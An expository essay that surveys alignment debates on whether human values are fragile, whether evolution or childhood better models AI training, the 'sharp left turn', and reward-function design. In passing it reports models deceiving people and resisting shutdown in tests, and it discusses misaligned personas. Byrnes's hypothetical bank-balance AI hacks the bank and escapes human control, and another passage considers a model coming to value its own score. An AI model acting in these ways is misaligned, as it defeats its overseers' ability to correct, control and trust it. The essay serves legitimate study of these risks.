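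Carlsmith gives several cases in which the fragility claim does not hold. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would leave nearly the whole universe to others, even though its goal sounds similar to wanting as many paperclips as possible. An agent that cares even a little about how things go by someone else's standards might give up a small share of its resources to satisfy them. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks.

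The argument that tiny differences in values always ruin the future also seems to imply that a person can't trust her friends with it, or even herself after a good book has slightly changed her values. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best possible experience, or a life of bliss in a simulation, and Yudkowsky gives both as examples of futures that have lost nearly all their worth. Carlsmith mentions this partly as a reason to doubt the abstract argument. He guesses that small variations on one person would often reach the same values after reflection, and says he wouldn't be surprised if other people's ideal futures struck him as pretty great. He acknowledges that AIs differ from people far more than people differ from one another, so even if humans' values are close enough to each other's, an AI's might not be.

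Turner and Pope doubt that values are fragile because they doubt that minds work by searching for the highest score. In essays from late 2022, Turner argued that caring about something does not require being able to judge it perfectly. A mother who wants her son to be happy doesn't look for the plan she would rate highest, since that plan might fool her. Her idea of happiness can therefore give absurd answers in extreme cases without leading her to seek those cases out. Shard theory also implies that an AI could have many learned values at once, so even an imperfect concern for people might keep some influence alongside the others. Pope wrote in 2023 that human value formation isn't that complex, and put the chance of catastrophe from AI at about 5%.

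Turner's description fits people well, but it is less reassuring about a planner that considers vastly more options than any person could. Such a planner might accidentally come across a plan that exploits a flaw in its values, and it would then have to recognise the flaw.

### Small changes to rewards and upbringing

Human variation provides some direct evidence about how fragile learned values are, because people differ in reward circuitry and upbringing while the rest of the learning process stays much the same. Psychopathy is the most worrying case. In Byrnes's formula for social reward, setting the friend-or-enemy signal to zero would remove both sympathy and spite but leave hunger, curiosity and the taste for chocolate unchanged. A learner with that one change might grow up clever, charming and indifferent to other people's pain.

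Roughly 1% of adults have psychopathy, which involves a lack of guilt and of concern for others. In a 2005 study of seven-year-old twins, Essi Viding and her colleagues attributed about two thirds of the difference between the most callous children and the rest to genes. Psychopathy looks like a case of fragility, because someone with mostly ordinary drives can end up with values that most people would reject.

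But nobody has shown that the underlying difference is small or comes down to one signal. Callousness also varies by degrees. Many people who are somewhat colder than average still keep their promises and look after their children, which suggests that values usually shift gradually as reward circuitry varies. Upbringing can offset part of the risk. In a 2016 study of 561 adoptive families by Luke Hyde and colleagues, toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous, even if they had little or no contact with those mothers. The link was weaker when adoptive mothers gave the toddlers a lot of praise and encouragement.

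Comparisons between cultures test much larger differences in experience. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran it in 15 small-scale societies and reported in 2001 that the average offer in each society ranged from 26% to 58%. Even the lowest average was well above what purely selfish players would be expected to offer. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched written accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours and being brave. They reported in 2019 that 961 of the 962 judgements they found were favourable.

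People with very different upbringings therefore broadly agree about which kinds of behaviour are good, but disagree widely about whom to be good to. A slaveholder in 1800 could sincerely have praised kindness, courage and fairness, as most people do now. A future built to his taste would still horrify most people now, because he did not extend those values to the people he enslaved.

It is harder to say whether he would have changed his mind after reflection. Two readers debated cases like this in the comments on Zvi's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a roundup of responses to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One argued that people can't extend their values to new situations without first changing those values. He said people often dislike new things, such as the phonograph or rock music, and come to like them only after repeated exposure. He concluded that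 even a computer copy of a human mind would be a poor judge of a superintelligence's stranger choices. The other replied that people are always learning, so a copy that kept learning would judge as humans normally do. He thought slaveholders either did not value freedom for everyone or had never thought hard enough about the freedom of Africans.

If the first reader is right, reflective values depend partly on what a person happens to encounter and in what order, which would make them more sensitive to upbringing than surveys of moral rules suggest. But all the people in these studies had human bodies, needed other people, and had limited power. Their experience therefore shows how values respond to variation around the human design, but not what would happen with a very different design or with a mind that nobody could stop.

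### Whether language models weaken the old case

Yudkowsky illustrated the complexity of value with a machine that grants wishes. If someone asks it to get his mother away from the centre of a burning building, it might throw her out of a window. To grant the wish properly, the machine would have to account for his wanting her alive and unhurt, and for many other things he never thought to mention.

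Barnett argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, already supplied much of this knowledge. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when their words were imprecise. He accepts that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) never thought a powerful AI would fail to understand human values, and that they always thought making it care about those values would be a further difficulty. But he thinks they also expected it to be hard to build a function that people could use to find out how good any outcome is. An AI that merely understood human values might lie or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gave its judgements openly, and Barnett thinks they were approaching those of an average person. He concludes that this part of the problem was easier than MIRI had thought.

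Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. Observation can correct a mind's bad predictions but not its wrong preferences. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because somebody has to get all that detail into the AI's preferences, which is harder and more dangerous than instilling a single bit of information.

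Psychopathy shows that people can know right from wrong without caring about it. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to offenders with psychopathy, other offenders and healthy volunteers, and found similar judgements in all three groups. An AI could presumably also know without caring. One commenter asked how anybody could know that this was true of GPT-4, given how little people understand about how language models work inside. Another thought that current models do care about people's preferences to some extent, and that the difficulty is making powerful models care reliably. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without adding separate filters, stop users from talking models out of their rules.

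A year later, Barnett regretted his wording but not his main point. He had meant that language models usually both understand instructions and carry them out as intended. This counts against the old picture of a machine that takes a badly specified goal literally, but it is weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do.

Part of the dispute was again about the meaning of "values". Barnett meant roughly what people say they value when asked. MIRI often meant what people would value after very long and careful reflection, which would require new moral ideas as well as knowledge of existing ones.

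Conditional description length helps clarify the rest. One participant said Barnett had, in effect, found a very short message that points to human values, namely code that queries GPT about what is good. Barnett accepted this summary. A critic answered that code for dialling a random phone number and asking whoever picks up would be just as short, and nobody thinks that solves the problem. Others replied that a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking.

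If an AI has a good model of human values, describing those values as a goal takes little additional information, but something still has to connect the model to what the AI does. The same knowledge also shortens the descriptions of other goals. An AI that understands people well can represent "what people want" in a few bits, and "what makes people give high ratings" in about as few. Another commenter therefore thought it matters which goal is simplest given everything the AI already knows, because training might find that goal first.

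A single error can also corrupt a short message. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a version of GPT-2, a small language model, to write text that people rated highly. A one-character bug reversed the sign of the reward, which reversed the model's goal but left its knowledge intact. The model still wrote fluent English, but it learned to write sexually explicit text because the raters had been told to rate such text very low.

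### The dispute since 2025

Yudkowsky now relies less on the original fragility thesis. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* quotes him as saying that his book with Soares does not argue for the thesis very strongly, because current methods are too poor to produce a near miss, such as an AI that values love, fun and honour but not music. Yudkowsky expects an AI whose goals look roughly right in training but then lead to very different outcomes.

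The economist Robin Hanson still read the book as a claim that almost any change in values is fatal. According to his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the book argues that people can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want in other situations, just as nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream. Hanson objected that if developers could predict even the broad features of an AI's values, they could choose features they liked. That would help only if getting the broad features right were enough, and the fragility thesis denies that it is.

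Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote his essay, accepts that human values are fragile in one sense. If an AI pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, and none of its goals is exactly right, the result would be roughly worthless to people. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, and that such AIs can tolerate more error. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that agrees with honesty throughout training. The second AI might still refuse to lie in every dangerous situation it met. Similarly, a program can reliably recognise photographs of cats without a concept of a cat good enough to design the most catlike image possible.

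Carlsmith takes some comfort from the behaviour of existing models. They have deceived people and resisted being shut down in tests, but mostly for reasons a person can recognise, such as finishing the task or being helpful. He had seen no especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of an alien long-term goal. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes a more familiar kind of failure and identifies misaligned personas, or characters that a model takes on, as the main example developers have had to deal with in practice. A model trained on most of what people have written learns how villains think as well as how decent people do, so its knowledge of human values doesn't determine which of them it will act on.

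An AI that has to make money without breaking the law also has a reason to look for loopholes, and Carlsmith thinks relying on strange motives in machines smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. He had seen underdeveloped arguments that a slightly wrong goal would ruin the future, but no comparable argument that a slightly wrong standard of obedience would lead an AI to seize power. As of 2026, no AI has had enough control over the world to test directly whether values are fragile.

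## Whether evolution or a single lifetime is the better comparison for AI training

Nobody can yet test what a powerful AI would do with the future, so people argue from processes that have already produced intelligent creatures with values. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who use contraception. A child's brain learns from rewards such as sweetness and company, and the child usually grows up to love her family. Comparing AI training with natural selection tends to make people pessimistic and comparing it with childhood tends to make them hopeful, although Byrnes prefers the childhood comparison and is still pessimistic.

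### The inference from contraception

In 2022, Yudkowsky summarized the older argument that an AI trained very hard on an exact measure of success could still end up pursuing something else. He pointed out that this happened in the only case we know about, since selection favoured fitness throughout our ancestors' history and people do not pursue it.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, addresses the inference that because evolution resembles a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and humans do not want to minimise that loss, AIs will not want to minimise theirs. The essay objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but concedes that people can get round this by imagining a person who does. A bigger problem is that one case can't show what training always does. It can only refute the claim that a learner must come to want whatever its training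 selects for, though some people who cite evolution intend only to refute that claim.

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, disputes that humans are a failure by evolution's standard. He judges a species by how well it is doing, and there are more than eight billion people but only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He adds that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that several ancient civilisations understood contraception, so it predates modern technology. This is a fair point about results so far, but Yudkowsky's argument is about motives. People multiplied while wanting food, sex and company, and in many countries they now have too few children to replace themselves. An AI could similarly do what its developers want for a long time without sharing their aims.

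In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution mainly to show how hard it is to predict what training will produce. An observer might have guessed that selection for finding energy-rich food would lead to a taste for sugar, but would hardly have guessed that people would invent sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. The book's online supplement, which Byrnes recommends as a statement of the pessimists' case, also addresses the objection that developers already make their AIs nice and obedient. The example of evolution suggests one possible answer to this objection, that early humans would also have looked as if they cared about reproduction.

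### Engineers in the place of evolution

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, asks what in AI development would correspond to evolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly whatever human minds can. In his example, people write a learning algorithm, which then produces a trained Pac-Man player. Byrnes argues against matching evolution with the learning algorithm and the brain with the trained player, even though evolution and the brain also form two layers.

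Byrnes thinks this comparison holds only if three things are true of AGI:

- An automatic search finds the algorithm that the AGI runs.
- The search does most of the design work, so the programmers don't know how the result learns.
- The result can go on gaining knowledge after the search stops, just as a person can work out a hard question without waiting for her descendants to evolve.

He expects AGI to meet at most two of these conditions. In the comparison he prefers, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to a training run, and the adult to the trained model. Evolution's only counterpart is the engineers.

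One of his reasons is that people invented every well-known learning algorithm, just as the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but designed their aircraft themselves. Automatic search works best for things that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms suit it less well because they take a lot of computation to run and rest on fairly simple principles.

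Speed is another reason. If it took months to test how well each candidate brain learned, a search would yield only dozens of bits of information in the time available, enough to adjust some settings but not to design a brain. By Byrnes's later count, a 2019 search for better language-model designs contributed just 385 bits. He also expects searches to find inefficient designs. For example, a network might have to build a memory out of matrix multiplications, even though the computer already has memory chips.

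Byrnes admits it is hard to rule out that training could produce a system that already knows a lot about the world and can keep learning without further changes to its weights. He thought GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did this a little, and wrote that the comparison with evolution might be acceptable if a system could do it without limit. Language models can now work for much longer with fixed weights, so this possibility matters more than it did in 2021.

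Byrnes's essay is about how people will build AGI, and he said he had no idea which method would make it easier to build AGI safely. Pope applied the comparison to values the following year.

### What childhood suggests about values

Pope argued in 2022 that selection never acted on human values directly. It acted on genes, which set up the brain's learning rules (L) and reward circuitry (R), and these produced values in a particular environment (E). Anyone who knew all three would learn nothing more about a person's values by studying selection:

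P(values | L, R, E, selection) = P(values | L, R, E)

Pope considers human learning the closer parallel to AI training because training adjusts the network that does the thinking, as experience adjusts a brain. Human learning also provides more evidence, since the human species evolved only once, but billions of people have grown up with slightly different rewards and surroundings, and researchers can still observe people learning. Pope gave about 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else. He later shifted a lot of weight to experiments on machine learning.

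The formula is right, but it leaves out the step that matters most to a designer, which is choosing the reward circuitry. Natural selection produced the human version, whereas engineers have to choose an AI's, and knowing how children learn from human rewards doesn't tell them how to choose well. One commenter asked about a snake with human intelligence raised in human society, and Pope agreed that it would probably come to value very different things because it would lack human-like reward circuitry.

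Pope also thought selection had almost no chance of making people value fitness. Ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so none of them could desire it, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about the difficulty of the concept in 2007. Pope concluded that AI developers don't face the same obstacle, since the things people value are usually easy to form concepts of. The missing concept explains well why nobody tries to maximise fitness, but it is a weaker explanation of why people choose to have few children, because our ancestors did know what a child was.

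Pope does not claim that humans are aligned with their own reward systems. He thinks most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a beloved relative, because they have come to care about the relative and not just about reward. He also expects that someone who loves dogs would still want dogs to exist after becoming enormously powerful.

Alignment theorists had discussed how to build an AI that wants as many diamonds as possible, and had suggested ideas such as searching an idealised AI's hypotheses for anything that represents carbon atoms. In 2022, Turner wrote that he saw little reason to expect such ideas to work. He proposed studying how people come to care about diamonds, since some people do and a real process must lead them to. He imagined that aliens had trained computers made of protein, some of which ended up with human values,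 and had left a few billion of these computers on Earth. He argued that alignment researchers would surely make examining them their top priority.

A critic replied that people treat each other well partly because they have similar amounts of power, and that people often treat animals badly. Defenders of Turner's approach answered that some people care deeply about animals, and that parents love children who are much weaker than they are. One defender added that picking the most caring of 1,000 people takes only about ten bits of selection (log₂ 1,000), so deliberate design might go much further. That calculation shows how common such people are, but not whether their concern for others would survive unlimited power.

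### Learning that dies with each generation

Human history is also relevant to how suddenly an AI might change. People have much the same brains as their ancestors of 100,000 years ago, yet they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for a possible moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve and the methods that kept it aligned stop working.

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities jumped because people became able to pass on a useful amount of knowledge. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection makes one. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as selection.

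Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Companies put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than into millions of small models that they then delete. He still thinks AI progress could become very fast, for instance if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data, but that would not show that evolution was a good guide.

He makes a related argument about contraception. The brain of a woman in a modern city started learning from scratch there, so he counts ancestral and modern people as separate training runs on different data. The difference in their behaviour therefore doesn't show that a trained system goes wrong in new surroundings.

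*We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a quick response to the post, calls part of the post's account of evolution misleading. Some animals also pass on what they learn, as when young songbirds copy their elders, so culture can't explain the human jump without some account of why human culture kept accumulating.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objected to Pope's conclusion. He thought AIs that do AI research or create training data would closely resemble humans who teach each other, the process Pope held responsible for the jump. The point about separate training runs did not reassure him either. He argued that if values depend so heavily on each run's data and conditions, developers who keep changing both should expect surprises.

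Mowshowitz also imagined a history in which civilisation developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their fitness. He argued that everyone would treat that history as a reason for optimism about AI, so the actual history must be some reason for pessimism.

Pope replied that the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the human jump was without any general tendency for learning systems to make such jumps. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the tendency exists, and that it would certainly have produced the human jump, then the jump raises their estimate to 81% if it had only a 10% chance of happening otherwise. If the jump had a 90% chance of happening anyway, because of culture, their estimate rises only to 32%. Pope thinks the jump was practically certain anyway. Mowshowitz is right that the jump is unlikely to provide no evidence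 at all, but Pope's explanation could make that evidence very weak.

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees that evolution is not a great analogy for AI training and replaces it with an imaginary designer called Ev, who writes the human reward function and then goes away. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay that discusses his view, puts her absence at 100,000 years. Ev gave people a liking for sweet things, which worked well where they then lived, but she did not foresee ice cream or cola. She also gave them an urge to explore their surroundings, which some now satisfy by exploring video games indoors.

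In the story, Ev corresponds to an AI's programmers, and human learning corresponds to the AI's training. This keeps Pope's comparison between training and a lifetime but restores part of the warning about contraception. The woman in the city did start learning afresh, but with rewards that suited another way of life.

In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope had already rejected attempts to put programmers in evolution's place, because programmers choose their methods for very different reasons. Programmers also have foresight that selection lacks, and they don't have to leave the process alone for 100,000 years. In another discussion, Pope stressed that engineers have better tools too, since they can calculate how each weight affects the result, whereas selection only favours whole animals that happened to do better. He thinks this gives engineers more control even if they don't understand the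 network's inner workings. However, this control helps only if they are training on the right measure.

Byrnes accepts that developers can hope to do better than Ev. In the discussion of his review, he said that an AI robustly motivated to be obedient could apply that motivation in many new situations. He worries that the motivation might only have looked like obedience.

### Why Byrnes expects non-human motives

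Byrnes, Turner and Pope all think a fairly crude innate reward system trains a large learner. Turner and Pope find this encouraging because it suggests that developers could get good values from simple rewards without specifying those values exactly. Byrnes replies that this requires the right kind of rewards, and that most possible rewards are the wrong kind.

*Two subsystems* sorts the drives that an AI's designers could include into three categories:

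| Category | Examples | Do people have them? | Would a brain-like AGI have them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, perhaps attention to human speech | Yes | Yes |
| B: all other human drives | Those behind sympathy, guilt, disgust and hunger | Usually | Only if developers learn how they work and add them |
| C: anything else | Raising a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes, by default |

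He expects developers to take the shortest route to a capable system by copying the brain's learning algorithm and adding the drives in category A. Nobody knows how the social drives in category B work, and a system can be intelligent without them, so developers would have no immediate reason to find out. They would use category C instead, because a reward for the result they want is easy to write and works well at first.

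Byrnes illustrates this with an AI that receives reward when a bank balance rises. While the AI is weak, it might earn money in the ways its programmers intended. Once it is more capable, it could borrow money or hack into the bank, and it might try to escape human control because people could interfere.

He doesn't think category C is all bad. It also includes a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, though nobody knows how to write one. It may include other drives that would make AI safer. He calls for a research field devoted to designing reward functions.

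Even the right reward function might not be enough. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning for as long as it runs, so its motives could change after its developers had checked them. He compares the AGI to a new president who sincerely wants to avoid corruption but can't control what he will want in a few years.

This is a good argument against expecting an arbitrary reward to produce human values. It is less convincing as a forecast, because it assumes that developers will build AI on the brain's principles and start it from scratch. Language models learn first by predicting human writing, and only then from rewards. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes accepts that this imitation may help them obey instructions in a common-sense way. He thinks this won't work for brain-like AGI, because nothing in biology learns by turning observations directly into behaviour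 as these models do.

### Rewards and alignment training in language models

Pope's button example assumes that learners come to care about particular things and not about reward itself. His explanation of why nobody values fitness suggests that this might be less true of language models. A baby has no concept of its own reward system, so by his reasoning it can't come to value it. A language model has read about scores and graders before it is ever rewarded, so it could come to value its score, though the argument doesn't show that it would.

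People mostly don't seek reward for its own sake, but even they sometimes pursue money or approval, which help with many other things. Money and approval may be the nearest human equivalents of a score, since people can easily notice and think about them, unlike the activity of their own reward circuits.

Pope also expects alignment training to keep working as AI improves. In his 2023 post he listed eight alignment techniques, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better ways of dividing computing power between a model's size and its data. He didn't expect any of the 88 pairings of a technique with an advance to fail badly, even though no one had designed the advances to be compatible with the techniques. He thought switching to a new design might upset some settings, but that ordinary engineering could fix this. He suggested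 testing randomly chosen pairings.

He was more worried about data. He thought a model's values depend much more on its training data than on its design, so a series of models that each train on the previous one's output could drift away from human values in ways that are hard to predict. He still considered this risk manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations.

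Mowshowitz replied that these techniques had all worked on models of roughly similar ability. He accepted that this was some good news, since they might have failed even on those models, but pessimists expect them to fail when models become much more capable. The comparison with childhood doesn't help much, because no child has ever become vastly more capable than all the people around her.
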